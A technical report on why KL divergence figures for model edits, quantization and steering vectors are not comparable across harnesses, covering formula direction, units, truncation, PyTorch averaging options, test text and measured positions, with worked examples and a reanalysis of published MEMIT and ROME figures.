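# Why KL divergence figures from different model-editing tools cannot be compared, and how to report them so that others can check them

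## What a KL divergence figure is and how an editing tool produces one

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers who edit a trained language model use it to measure the edit's side effects. They run the original and edited models on the same text and calculate how far the predictions have moved. A figure near zero suggests that the edit affected only what it was meant to, while a large one suggests damage, meaning an unwanted loss of ability or a change in behaviour elsewhere.

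Published KL divergence figures can be very hard to reconcile. For MEMIT, a method that writes new facts into a model's weights, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) reported a KL divergence of 0.00000029 on GPT-2 XL. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.81 on the same model, more than two million times as much. Both papers define KL divergence with the same formula, so the gap must come from how each team calculated it, what each team did to the model beforehand, or both.

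In this report, an edit is any deliberate change to a trained model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or to its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes as it processes text). The reference model is the unedited model that researchers compare the edited one with. A harness is software that applies an edit, measures its effects, or does both.

### From text to probabilities

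A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate component, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens. After each token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. One recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, according to *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026).

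A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary

Here z(w) is the logit of token w. The result is the next-token distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to one. After the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Seattle" and spreads the rest over the other tokens. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

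### The formula and a worked example

Let P be the reference model's next-token distribution at one position in a text, and Q the edited model's distribution at the same position. The KL divergence from P to Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) ), with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary

Each term compares the two models' probabilities for one token and weights the comparison by the reference model's probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it. If the reference model generated the next token, the edited model's surprisal would exceed the reference model's by KL(P‖Q) on average.

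Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the edited model gives them 0.999 and 0.001.

| Token | Reference model | Edited model | Contribution in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.999) = −0.094 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.001) = +0.461 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.367 |

The KL divergence is 0.367 nats, or about 0.53 bits. Both models give the first token the higher probability, so a test that compared only the most likely token would find no change. The divergence comes from the second token, which has a probability of 0.1 in the reference model and close to zero in the edited model. The second token's term is 0.461 nats, and the first token's negative term brings the sum down to 0.367.

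KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, although single terms in the sum can be negative, as the first row shows. If a harness prints a negative total, the cause is rounding. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) documents such results from low-precision calculations in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

KL divergence has no upper limit. In the example, each further tenfold cut in the edited model's probability for the second token adds about 0.23 nats, so the divergence grows without bound as that probability approaches zero and is infinite at exactly zero. Softmax on its own never yields an exact zero, but a harness can create one by keeping only each model's most likely tokens and discarding the others. *Displacement Is Not Direction* works through such a case.

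KL divergence is also not symmetric. The same two distributions give 0.367 nats from the reference model to the edited model but 0.100 nats in the other direction, because the edited model's probabilities then weight the sum and the second token has little effect on it. In this report, KL divergence runs from the reference model to the edited one unless stated otherwise.

KL divergence is appealing partly because it covers the whole vocabulary. The older test for side effects of a knowledge edit compared the probabilities of only two tokens, the correct answer and the newly inserted one, so it missed changes to other tokens. In an example from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome also makes a mention of the Louvre raise the logits of related words such as "Vatican". *G²PTQ* (2026) makes a similar case for using KL divergence on compressed models, arguing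 that accuracy scores are noisy and often barely fall at 4-bit precision even when the model has degraded.

### The kinds of edit

The first group of cases comes from knowledge editing. Its dominant methods find where the model stores a fact, then change the weights there, an approach researchers call locate-then-edit. To find the place, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran each factual prompt three ways: normally, with random noise over the subject's name, and with the noise still present but one internal state restored to its normal value. Restoring states at the last token of the subject's name did much to bring back the right answer when those states were in the model's middle layers, or processing stages. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, was the part of the layer that mattered most at that token.

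Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a single weight matrix in one such block. It treats the matrix as a store of keys and values. The key is a vector that stands for the subject, averaged over several random contexts. ROME optimizes the value, also a vector, so that the model predicts the new fact. It then adds to the matrix the smallest correction, in a suitable sense, that links the key to the value.

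MEMIT extends this to many facts and several layers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) spread each change over layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and inserted up to 10,000 facts in one operation. The setting λ, typically 15,000, balances old associations against new ones. A higher λ protects the old associations more, which makes the edit gentler.

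Readers of configuration files can mistake a KL term that helps shape the edit for the damage figure that a harness reports afterwards. ROME uses such a term to limit how far predictions drift on prompts of the form "[subject] is a". It computes the divergence from the edited model to the reference model. Some MEMIT set-ups also have a KL coefficient in their settings.

Quantization, another kind of edit, stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. llama.cpp is a widely used open-source program for running models, and *Perplexity*, the documentation for its measuring tool, lists results for Llama 3 8B. The 16-bit model takes 14.97 GiB. An 8-bit version takes 7.96 GiB and has a mean KL divergence of 0.0014 from the 16-bit model, while a version at roughly 4 bits takes 4.58 GiB and has a mean divergence of 0.031. Quantization is meant to leave the model's behaviour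 unchanged, so any real divergence is unwanted, whereas a knowledge edit should produce a large divergence on prompts about the edited fact.

Steering vectors change a model's output without changing its weights. While the model runs, the harness adds a fixed vector to the hidden state (the list of numbers that the model carries from layer to layer at each token) to push the output towards some trait, such as a tone or a topic. A coefficient scales the vector and so sets the edit strength. When the coefficient is zero, the model is the same as the reference model. MEMIT uses the same mechanism in an intermediate step. It searches for a vector that produces the new fact when added to a hidden state, then calculates the change to the weights.

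### How a harness produces the figure

A harness first needs two models, a reference and a candidate to compare with it. The reference is usually the model at its original precision. *Task-Phase-Conditioned Expert Routing Is Not a Reliable Proxy for Quantization Sensitivity* (2026) instead measures heavily compressed models against an 8-bit version, on the grounds that 8-bit models track the original closely. This is a reasonable shortcut for ranking the candidates, but a KL divergence of zero then means agreement with the 8-bit model rather than with the original.

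The next input is the test text, the prompts or documents on which the harness compares the two models. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used short prompts about facts close to the edited one. For an edit that changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, a test prompt might be "The native language of Montesquieu is". Developers of llama.cpp conventionally use WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. *G²PTQ* adds random samples from a set of conversations and a set of mathematics problems. For a model trained to converse, the harness may also wrap each prompt in a chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The tokenizer then converts the text into a sequence of tokens.

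Both models must be given the same sequence. If each generated its own continuation, one different word early on would change the context, and every later comparison would mix the effect of that change with the effect of the edit. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the usual remedy, teacher forcing. The reference model generated answers to 15 prompts, and the quantized model then predicted the next token at every position in those answers without adding text of its own. The two models ranked the same token first at 6,407 of 6,531 positions. Because the preceding text was identical at each position, the 124 disagreements reflect only the quantization.

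The harness also has to select the measured positions, which are the places in the sequence where it compares the two distributions. For a short factual prompt, the natural position is the end, where the answer should follow, and Liu and colleagues measure at the last token of each query. A long document has thousands of possible positions, and a harness may use all of them or only some.

Both models produce logits at each measured position. Loading two large models at once takes a lot of memory, so llama.cpp splits the work into two runs. The first run passes the test text through the 16-bit model and writes its logits to a file, which takes up 37 GiB for Llama 3 on WikiText-2. The second run passes the same text through the quantized model, reads the file and computes the KL divergence token by token.

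The harness then averages the KL divergences, either over all measured positions at once or first within each prompt and then across prompts. If the two-token example were averaged with a thousand positions at which the edit changed nothing, the mean would be about 0.0004 nats.

The llama.cpp documentation warns that its numbers are "**not** directly comparable to those of other projects", because exact values depend strongly on implementation details. Within one project, this is fairly simple to fix. *Task-Phase-Conditioned Expert Routing Is Not a Reliable Proxy for Quantization Sensitivity* uses a single function to supply the settings for the reference and every candidate, so context length and batch size cannot differ by accident, a safeguard that two laboratories with separate code do not have.

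### Measurement choices and edit choices

Some of the decisions along this path concern the measurement and others concern the edit. A setting is a measurement choice if changing it can change the KL figure while the weights of both models, and any steering vector and its coefficient, stay fixed. Measurement choices include the reference model, the test text, the template, the measured positions, the direction of the formula, the averaging method, the arithmetic precision and the sample size. Two laboratories can agree on these choices in advance, and if they did not, either can measure the saved models again. The tokenizer is harder to align because it comes with the model, and laboratories that study different model families usually cannot share one.

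The edited model depends on choices such as the method, the layers, the edit strength and the number of facts, and the label "MEMIT" specifies few of them. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) applies MEMIT to layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J with λ at 15,000, and to layers 5 to 10 of a LLaMA model with λ at 4,000. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made one edit at a time, whereas Liu and colleagues made 2,000 together, so the two teams would have measured different things even if they had used the same measurement procedure. Earlier edits to the same model also matter. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-2 XL gradually lost performance as sequential MEMIT edits accumulated.

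Sometimes a harness's default settings determine part of the edit. In *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgements, ROME changes the layer set by the editing toolkit EasyEdit, without a new search for the best one. Numerical precision can affect both the edit and its measurement, because a harness that loads a model in 16-bit form may use that form for both.

Laboratories cannot settle edit choices by convention in the same way, because the best layer or strength for one model may be a poor one for another. They can match the settings where the models allow it, or vary a setting across a range and report the KL divergence at each value. Either way, they should also report the success rate, the share of cases in which the edit did what it was meant to do, because an edit that does almost nothing will have a low KL divergence. On one set of counterfactual edits to Llama 3 8B,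 Liu and colleagues found a KL divergence of 0.09 for WISE and 0.43 for MEMIT. However, WISE had inserted 18.0 per cent of the target facts and MEMIT 97.4 per cent, and the unedited model already gave the desired answer in 7.6 per cent of cases.

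## How the formula and the averaging change the number

Two harnesses can compare the same pair of models on the same text, at the same positions, and still report different KL divergences. Both start with two next-token distributions at each position, but they may differ in which distribution supplies the weights, which logarithm they use, which tokens they include and how they reduce thousands of values to one. Some of these choices multiply the result by a known factor, which a reader can undo, but others discard information, so the figure has to be recalculated from the logits.

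### Direction and unit

The two-token example gave 0.367 nats from the reference model to the edited one and 0.100 nats in the other direction. In the second sum, the first token contributes 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.90) = 0.1043 and the second contributes 0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.10) = −0.0046.

The reverse figure can also be the larger one. Suppose an edit raises one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and shrinks all the others in proportion. The divergence is 0.69 nats from the reference model to the edited one and 2.76 nats the other way. This kind of intrusion happens in knowledge editing. In the Louvre example from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, mentioning the museum also led the edited model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Since either direction can give the larger number, no conversion factor can turn one into the other.

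The unit is easier to deal with, since dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits, so 0.367 nats becomes 0.529 bits. Authors still have to name the unit, because both are in use. Mechanistic Validity's *D03 — KL Divergence*, a guide to testing whether a small circuit reproduces a full model's behaviour, describes the measure as a number of additional "nats (or bits)". The same two distributions could be reported as 0.100 in one paper and 0.529 in another.

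### Leaving tokens out and avoiding zeros

Storing a probability for every token at every position takes a lot of space, so some harnesses keep only the k most likely tokens. With k = 1, the two-token example keeps only the first token's term, and the harness reports −0.094, although KL divergence cannot be negative. If the harness first rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, both models give the first token a probability of 1 and the divergence is zero. A safer method treats all the discarded tokens as one extra token with their combined probability. If both models use the same grouping, the result can be lower than the full KL divergence but never higher.

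localbench, in *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, describes a harness of this type for compressed models in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. It works with the top 40 tokens. If a token is missing from one model's list, the harness assigns it the lowest log-probability on that list minus 2, which makes it about 7.4 times less likely than the last token listed. localbench argues that 40 tokens cover virtually all the probability, so the error is negligible.

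That is plausible for light quantization, where the two lists mostly overlap, but it can fail after a severe edit. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1, the edited model gives it 0.00000001, and the last token on the edited model's list has a probability of 0.0001. The exact contribution is 1.61 nats, but the harness would record 0.89. For a token that only just missed the list, the harness overstates the contribution because the substitute probability is too low.

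Other harnesses impose a small minimum probability to avoid dividing by zero. In *Where is the source code for kl_div?*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user posted a function that raises anything below 0.0000001 to that value. For a token with a probability of 0.1 in the reference model and zero in the edited one, this turns an infinite term into 1.38 nats. A minimum a thousand times smaller would give 2.07 nats, so the result depends on which constant the programmer chose.

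Adding a constant to every token's probability causes a different problem when the vocabulary is large. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 248,320 tokens, so adding 0.0000001 to each raises the total by 0.025. If a harness did this to the edited model alone and then rescaled the probabilities, it could report a divergence of up to about 0.025 nats for two identical models. That is not far below the 0.031 that llama.cpp's developers measured for a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B. A harness can avoid most of these problems by calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits, because even a probability so small that the computer rounds it to zero has an ordinary logarithm, such as −115.

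### Exact sums and sampled estimates

At a single position, a harness can compute the KL divergence exactly by adding up the terms for the whole vocabulary. It cannot do this for whole texts, because there are infinitely many. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) examines the usual alternative, sampling. The first model generates some texts, and the researcher averages ln(p/q) over them, where p and q are the probabilities the first and second models give each text. This method is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but single estimates vary a lot and can be negative.

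In the two-token example, a token sampled from the reference model has a 90 per cent chance of being the first token, which gives an estimate of −0.104, and a 10 per cent chance of being the second, which gives 4.605. The expected estimate is 0.367, but about 35 per cent of ten-token samples contain only the first token and so give a negative estimate.

Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that still samples the text but calculates the exact KL divergence at each step, given the words so far, and adds up the results. The estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of plain sampling. It takes little extra computation, because the models have to compute those distributions anyway. A harness that uses teacher forcing on text generated by the reference model does nearly the same calculation, but usually reports an average per position instead of a total.

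They tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They generated 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The table gives the mean estimate and its standard deviation.

| Estimator | One sample per prompt | Ten samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact sum at each step | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
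| Sampling with Schulman's correction | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

With one sample, the exact sums roughly halve the variance, so plain sampling would need about twice as many texts for the same precision. The third estimator, which John Schulman proposed in 2020 and which many training libraries use, adds a correction term that prevents negative estimates. In theory it is also unbiased. Amini and colleagues attribute its low average to numerical instability, and its wide spread to texts that the original model readily produces but the fine-tuned model almost never does. Taking ten samples narrowed the spread but did not change the bias.

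The figure of 6.76 is the total KL divergence for a whole continuation. Over 100 tokens, it would average 0.068 per token. Dividing by length would still not make it comparable with a typical editing result, because it is calculated from the fine-tuned model to the original, the reverse of the direction used in this report.

A shortcut that takes less computation considers only the token that actually comes next in the test text and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for it. The result is the logarithm of the ratio of their perplexities, where perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. In the llama.cpp results for Llama 3 8B, the log ratio is 0.028 and the KL divergence 0.031 for a 4-bit version, compared with 0.0004 and 0.0014 for the 8-bit version. The two quantities can differ because people, not the reference model, wrote the test text.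 The log ratio can be negative if an edit improves the predictions.

### PyTorch's averaging options

PyTorch's KL divergence function, kl_div, computes one term for each vocabulary token at each position. Its "reduction" setting controls how those terms are combined. According to PyTorch's documentation, the default, "mean", divides their sum by the number of elements in the output, which here is the number of positions times the vocabulary size. The two-token example therefore gives 0.183 instead of 0.367, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a true divergence of 0.367 would appear as 0.0000073. The developers warn that "mean" does not return the true KL divergence and recommend "batchmean".

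PyTorch's code for "batchmean" divides the sum by the length of the array's first dimension, so whether the result is the average KL divergence depends on how the harness arranges its data.

| Arrangement of the data | Result with "mean" | Result with "batchmean" |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution as a flat list | KL ÷ vocabulary size | KL ÷ vocabulary size |
| Positions × vocabulary | Average KL ÷ vocabulary size | Average KL |
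| Prompts × positions × vocabulary | Average KL ÷ vocabulary size | Average KL × positions per prompt |

The recommended option, "batchmean", is therefore correct only when the data has two dimensions. In a flat list, the first dimension is the vocabulary, so "batchmean" divides by the vocabulary size, just as "mean" does. With three dimensions, it adds up the values for all positions in each prompt, so longer prompts give larger figures.

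Dividing by the vocabulary size distorts comparisons between models with different vocabulary sizes. Two edits with the same true divergence would appear to differ fivefold if one model had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the other 250,000. Comparisons between edits of the same model are not distorted, because every figure shrinks by the same factor.

The function takes the log-probabilities of the model under test first and the target distribution second, and computes KL(target‖model). A user who enters the reference model first, following the order of the notation KL(P‖Q), gets the reverse direction. In the forum thread *The implementation of torch.nn.functional.kl_div()*, a user compared the distributions (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9). The function returned −1.065 under one setting and 0.135 under another, while the user's own calculation gave 0.044. Both outputs are wrong because the user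 entered plain probabilities where the function expects logarithms. With that corrected, the function would have returned 0.037, which still differs from 0.044 because the user's formula computed the divergence in the opposite direction.

### The two MEMIT figures

These options may explain much of the gap between the published KL divergences for MEMIT. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues reported 0.00000092 on GPT-J, while Liu and colleagues reported 0.43 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 470,000 times as much. The difference in models cannot be the main reason, because the gap is even wider on GPT-2 XL, which both teams tested.

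The studies also differ in the number of edits, with one in the first and 2,000 in the second. Neither team varied this number, so neither set of results isolates its effect. Large batches can harm a model. Meng and colleagues found that ROME performed well with up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32, though MEMIT performed much better with large numbers.

Alternatively, PyTorch may have divided the 2023 divergences by the vocabulary size, which is about 50,000 tokens for both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Multiplying by 50,000 turns the GPT-J figure of 0.00000092 into 0.046 and the GPT-2 XL figure of 0.00000029 into about 0.015. The remaining gaps are roughly ninefold between GPT-J and Llama and 56-fold on GPT-2 XL, and 2,000 edits might produce gaps of that size.

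The 2023 paper contains evidence that its KL figures are too small. It also reports the average gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the newly inserted one. On CounterFact+, a test that places the edited statement in front of each prompt, ROME moved this gap on GPT-2 XL from 0.08 to −0.38. The gap changed by 0.46, so the probabilities of the two tokens must have changed by at least 0.46 in total. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the KL divergence in nats is at least half the square of the total change in probabilities. The same bound holds for averages over prompts, so the mean KL divergence must be at least 0.46² / 2, or about 0.106, but the paper reports 0.000033.

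| Edit, tested on CounterFact+ | Change in the gap | Smallest possible mean KL | Published KL | Published KL × 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 medium | 0.36 | 0.065 | 0.000025 | 1.25 |
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 0.46 | 0.106 | 0.000033 | 1.65 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.010 | 0.0000090 | 0.45 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 0.23 | 0.026 | 0.000018 | 0.90 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 0.13 | 0.008 | 0.0000099 | 0.50 |

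Each of the five published values in the table is about 850 to 3,200 times smaller than its minimum. If both answers are single tokens, as the paper's definition of the gap implies, and both averages cover the same prompts, these figures cannot be the KL divergences that the paper's formula defines, however many edits the team made. All five would exceed their minimums if multiplied by 50,000.

This does not identify the cause, since any divisor above roughly 3,000 would also fit. It also does not directly test the two MEMIT figures from the ordinary CounterFact prompts, because the gap hardly moved there, though the same calculation presumably produced them. The accompanying repository, *Detecting Edit Failures in LLMs* (2023), is a fork of the MEMIT code with additional evaluation scripts. Its README does not give the averaging option. Without confirmation from the scripts, division by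 the vocabulary size remains a hypothesis, and 0.046 is an estimate that nobody should cite as a measurement. Even with this error, the 2023 paper's comparisons between methods on the same model would still be valid, because the divisor cancels out.

### Mean, median and maximum

A harness that calculates every KL divergence correctly still has to summarise the values. The llama.cpp documentation compares two versions of Llama 3 8B, one in BF16 and the other in FP16, both 16-bit number formats. The two versions are almost identical, so the comparison also measures noise, but the spread of the values matters more here.

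| Statistic over all measured positions | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| Minimum | −0.000059 |
| Median | 0.000013 |
| Mean | 0.000025 |
| 99th percentile | 0.000222 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.000799 |
| Maximum | 0.012206 |

The mean is about twice the median, and the maximum is nearly 500 times the mean. At most positions the two versions hardly differ, but a few positions with much larger divergences raise the mean. The negative minimum comes from rounding. If one laboratory reported the median and another the maximum, their figures for the same pair of models would differ by a factor of more than 900.

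The mean, median and maximum also measure different things. Consider an edit that causes a divergence of 0.01 nats at every position, and another that causes 1 nat at one position in a hundred and none elsewhere. Both have a mean of 0.01. The medians are 0.01 and zero, and the maximums are 0.01 and 1. The maximum cannot fall as a harness measures more positions, so it is comparable only between runs on the same text.

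Real edits can resemble the second case. In the llama.cpp results for the 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B with a mean KL divergence of 0.031, the median change in the probability of the text's actual next token was a drop of 0.024 percentage points. At one position in a thousand, the probability dropped by 56 points or more.

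## How the test text and the measured positions change the number

An edit rarely affects all text equally. Knowledge edits can be especially uneven, because their side effects tend to be concentrated in text related to the edited subject. The mean KL divergence therefore depends on how many affected positions the test text contains and whether the harness measures them.

### Texts in common use

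The usual test text for llama.cpp is WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopaedia articles. It suits quantization, which changes nearly every weight a little and has no particular subject, but averaging over it can hide the effect of a narrow edit. Suppose an edit causes a divergence of 2 nats wherever the edited fact comes up and changes nothing else. If the fact comes up at one position in 10,000, the mean divergence is 0.0002 nats, about a seventh of the figure for 8-bit quantization of Llama 3 8B.

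Researchers test knowledge edits with short prompts about neighbouring facts. These prompts detect local damage efficiently, but they don't measure changes in the model's output on code, conversation or anything else far from the edit.

Random contexts cover a wider range of text. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents edits that stop a model from reproducing passages of its training text. Each edit changes what a few neurons add to the hidden state when they are active. To look for side effects in OLMo-7B, the team measured KL divergence at 20 random positions per edit, in sentences from the model's training corpus. They also found places in other sentences where the correct next token was one the edits targeted, and counted how many of the model's correct predictions became wrong.

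One version of the edit suppresses a token that continues the memorized passage. Another promotes the token that marks the end of a text.

| Edit | Mean KL on random contexts | Correct predictions of targeted tokens that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the memorized token | 0.00043 nats | 19.3% |
| Promote the end-of-text token | 0.0030 nats | 8.8% |

On random contexts, suppressing the targeted tokens gives a KL divergence one seventh as large as pushing the model towards ending the text. On text that needs those tokens, suppression causes more than twice as many errors as the push. A likely reason is that suppressing a token does most harm where that token belongs, and 20 random positions will rarely include such a place, while a push towards ending the text can affect predictions anywhere. The two columns differ in measure as well as text, so the text may not explain the whole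 reversal. Measuring the KL divergence on both sets of contexts would separate the two effects.

localbench argues for test text that resembles actual use. Its test set has about 250,000 tokens in six categories: coding, general chat, tool calls, science questions, non-Latin scripts and documents of up to about 30,000 tokens. According to localbench, most KL benchmarks use Wikipedia text with a context of about 2,048 tokens, which is much easier for a compressed model. It gives this as the reason why its own figures exceed the 0.01 to 0.03 that readers may have seen for a common 4-bit format.

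The argument is plausible, since a compressed model may perform well on English articles and badly on Korean or tool calls. However, localbench's harness also calculates KL divergence differently from others, for example by using only the top 40 tokens, so comparing its figures with those from elsewhere cannot show how much of the increase comes from the text. Running WikiText-2 through the same harness would isolate the effect of the text.

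### The same edits with and without the edited statement

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the edits fixed and changing only the prompts. They took their edits from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with test prompts about other subjects whose correct answer is the same as the original one.

The extended benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct next word is "French" with or without the added statement, and an edit that changed only the intended fact would leave the model's prediction unchanged in both cases.

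The team compared ROME and MEMIT with constrained fine-tuning. This simpler method continues training the model on the new fact, but changes only one layer and limits how far each weight can move. The table gives the published KL divergences in millionths of a nat. These values are probably too small, but if they were all divided by the same number, the ratios in the last column are unaffected.

| Model and edit | Prompt alone | With the edited statement | Ratio |
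|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, fine-tuning | 14 | 14 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 medium, ROME | 1.6 | 25 | 16 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 7.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1.5 | 33 | 22 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 0.29 | 9.0 | 31 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 3.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 3.5 | 18 | 5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 0.92 | 9.9 | 11 |

On GPT-J, adding the statement before the prompt changes which method appears least damaging. MEMIT's KL divergence is less than a third of fine-tuning's with the prompt alone, but nearly twice fine-tuning's with the statement added. On GPT-2 medium, the method with the lowest divergence similarly changes from ROME to fine-tuning. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT stays lowest, but its advantage over fine-tuning shrinks from 25-fold to about 5 per cent. The paper says that fine-tuning takes the lead in general, which is true of its two other measures but not of KL divergence on GPT-2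 XL.

The subject keys in ROME and MEMIT may explain this. A prompt about Montesquieu alone contains nothing that closely matches Darrieux's key, so the edit has little effect. When her name appears in the context, the edit changes the model's internal state at that position, and later predictions can draw on the changed state. Fine-tuning has no such key, so its side effects probably depend less on whether the subject appears.

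The false statement also affects the unedited model. Unedited GPT-J gave the correct answer a higher probability than the one the edit inserts on 83 per cent of prompts without the statement and 63 per cent with it. The team suggests that the model tends to repeat what it has just read. This tendency cannot create a KL divergence on its own, because both models read the same prompt and an unedited model would match itself exactly. It could still magnify an edit's effect by bringing the probabilities of the two answers closer together. Adding the statement lowered the share of prompts on which the correct answer was more probable by 20 percentage points in the unedited model, 25 after fine-tuning, 42 after MEMIT and 46 after ROME, so MEMIT and ROME more than doubled the drop.

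Both versions of the prompt measure something useful. The prompt alone represents text that never mentions the edited subject, while CounterFact+ represents text in which the new fact has just come up, as it often will when people use the model for what it was edited to do. The team notes that fine-tuning copes less well than ROME and MEMIT when the question about the edited fact is reworded, so the CounterFact+ result does not make fine-tuning the better method overall.

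### One method on two datasets

Liu and colleagues found an even larger gap, but its cause is less certain. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ten methods, first using 2,000 facts from a version of CounterFact called MCF, and separately using 2,000 from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. WISE had a KL divergence of 0.09 on MCF, the lowest of the ten methods, but 1.75 on ZsRE, the seventh lowest.

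The edited facts changed along with the test queries, so the two figures describe two different edited models. They do not show that the ZsRE queries are 19 times more sensitive.

| | Tested on MCF queries | Tested on ZsRE queries |
|---|---|---|
| WISE with MCF facts | 0.09 | missing |
| WISE with ZsRE facts | missing | 1.75 |

Measuring the missing combinations would show whether the test text or the inserted facts caused the difference. If the model with MCF facts also had a divergence near 1.75 on ZsRE queries, the cause would be the test text, but if its divergence stayed near 0.09, the cause would be the inserted facts.

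Given the other methods' results, a general difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be the full explanation. MEMIT rose only from 0.43 to 0.59, and another method, RLedit, fell from 5.62 to 3.51. Apart from a few near-ties, the nine methods other than WISE kept the same order on both datasets. Something about WISE must interact with the facts, the queries or both.

A stronger edit does not seem to explain the rise either. WISE raised the success rate by only 2.5 percentage points on ZsRE, from 38.1 to 40.6 per cent, compared with 10 points on MCF.

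Even for a single method, no fixed ratio converts ZsRE figures to MCF figures. When Liu and colleagues varied how strongly MEMIT protected existing knowledge, the ZsRE figure ranged from 1.4 to 3.5 times the MCF figure.

### Which positions count

KL figures from two harnesses that use the same test text are comparable only if both measure at the same positions, and the usual names for these positions are ambiguous. The logits at the last token of a prompt give the prediction for the first token of the reply, so "last prompt token" and "first reply token" can refer to the same measurement. But "first reply token" can also mean the logits at that token, which give the prediction for the second reply token.

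Suppose a reply has 200 tokens, and the KL divergence is 0.5 nats for the prediction of the first token and 0.01 nats for each of the other 199. A harness that measures only the first prediction reports 0.50, one that averages over the reply reports 0.012, and one that adds up the values reports 2.49. If the first harness measured the second prediction by mistake, it would report 0.01 instead of 0.50.

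The table extends the example to shorter and longer replies.

| Reply length in tokens | First prediction | Mean over the reply | Sum over the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.012 | 2.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 10.49 |

As the reply grows, the value for the first prediction stays the same, the mean falls towards 0.01, and the sum keeps rising. The value for the first prediction shows whether the edited model starts differently, which matters because the rest of the reply depends on the start. The mean describes a typical token. If the reference model wrote the replies, averaging the sum over many of them gives the whole-text estimate that Amini and colleagues proposed. A reader who knows the number of positions can convert between the mean and the sum, but cannot recover the value for the first prediction from either.

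Liu and colleagues measure KL divergence only at the last token of each query, because words within an answer depend heavily on one another. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Measuring inside the answer could therefore add many small divergences that dilute the important one. They acknowledge that this choice misses longer-range dependencies and other valid continuations.

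The KL divergence at a single position can also mix a change in wording with a change in knowledge. Liu and colleagues asked the unedited Llama model 2,000 ZsRE questions and used another model, GPT-5-nano, to check the replies. About 33 per cent agreed with the dataset's answers. Even among those questions, the model ranked every token of the dataset's exact answer first in only 0.5 per cent of cases. The model could often produce the answer, but in different words or after a different opening. The distribution just after a question therefore partly reflects how the model tends to begin a reply. An edit that changes this tendency can raise the KL divergence while leaving the fact intact.

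An older version of llama.cpp divides a long test text into separate windows, clears the model's stored context between them, and computes the KL divergence only in the second half of each window. A 512-token window yields 255 measured positions, and each prediction has between 257 and 511 tokens of context.

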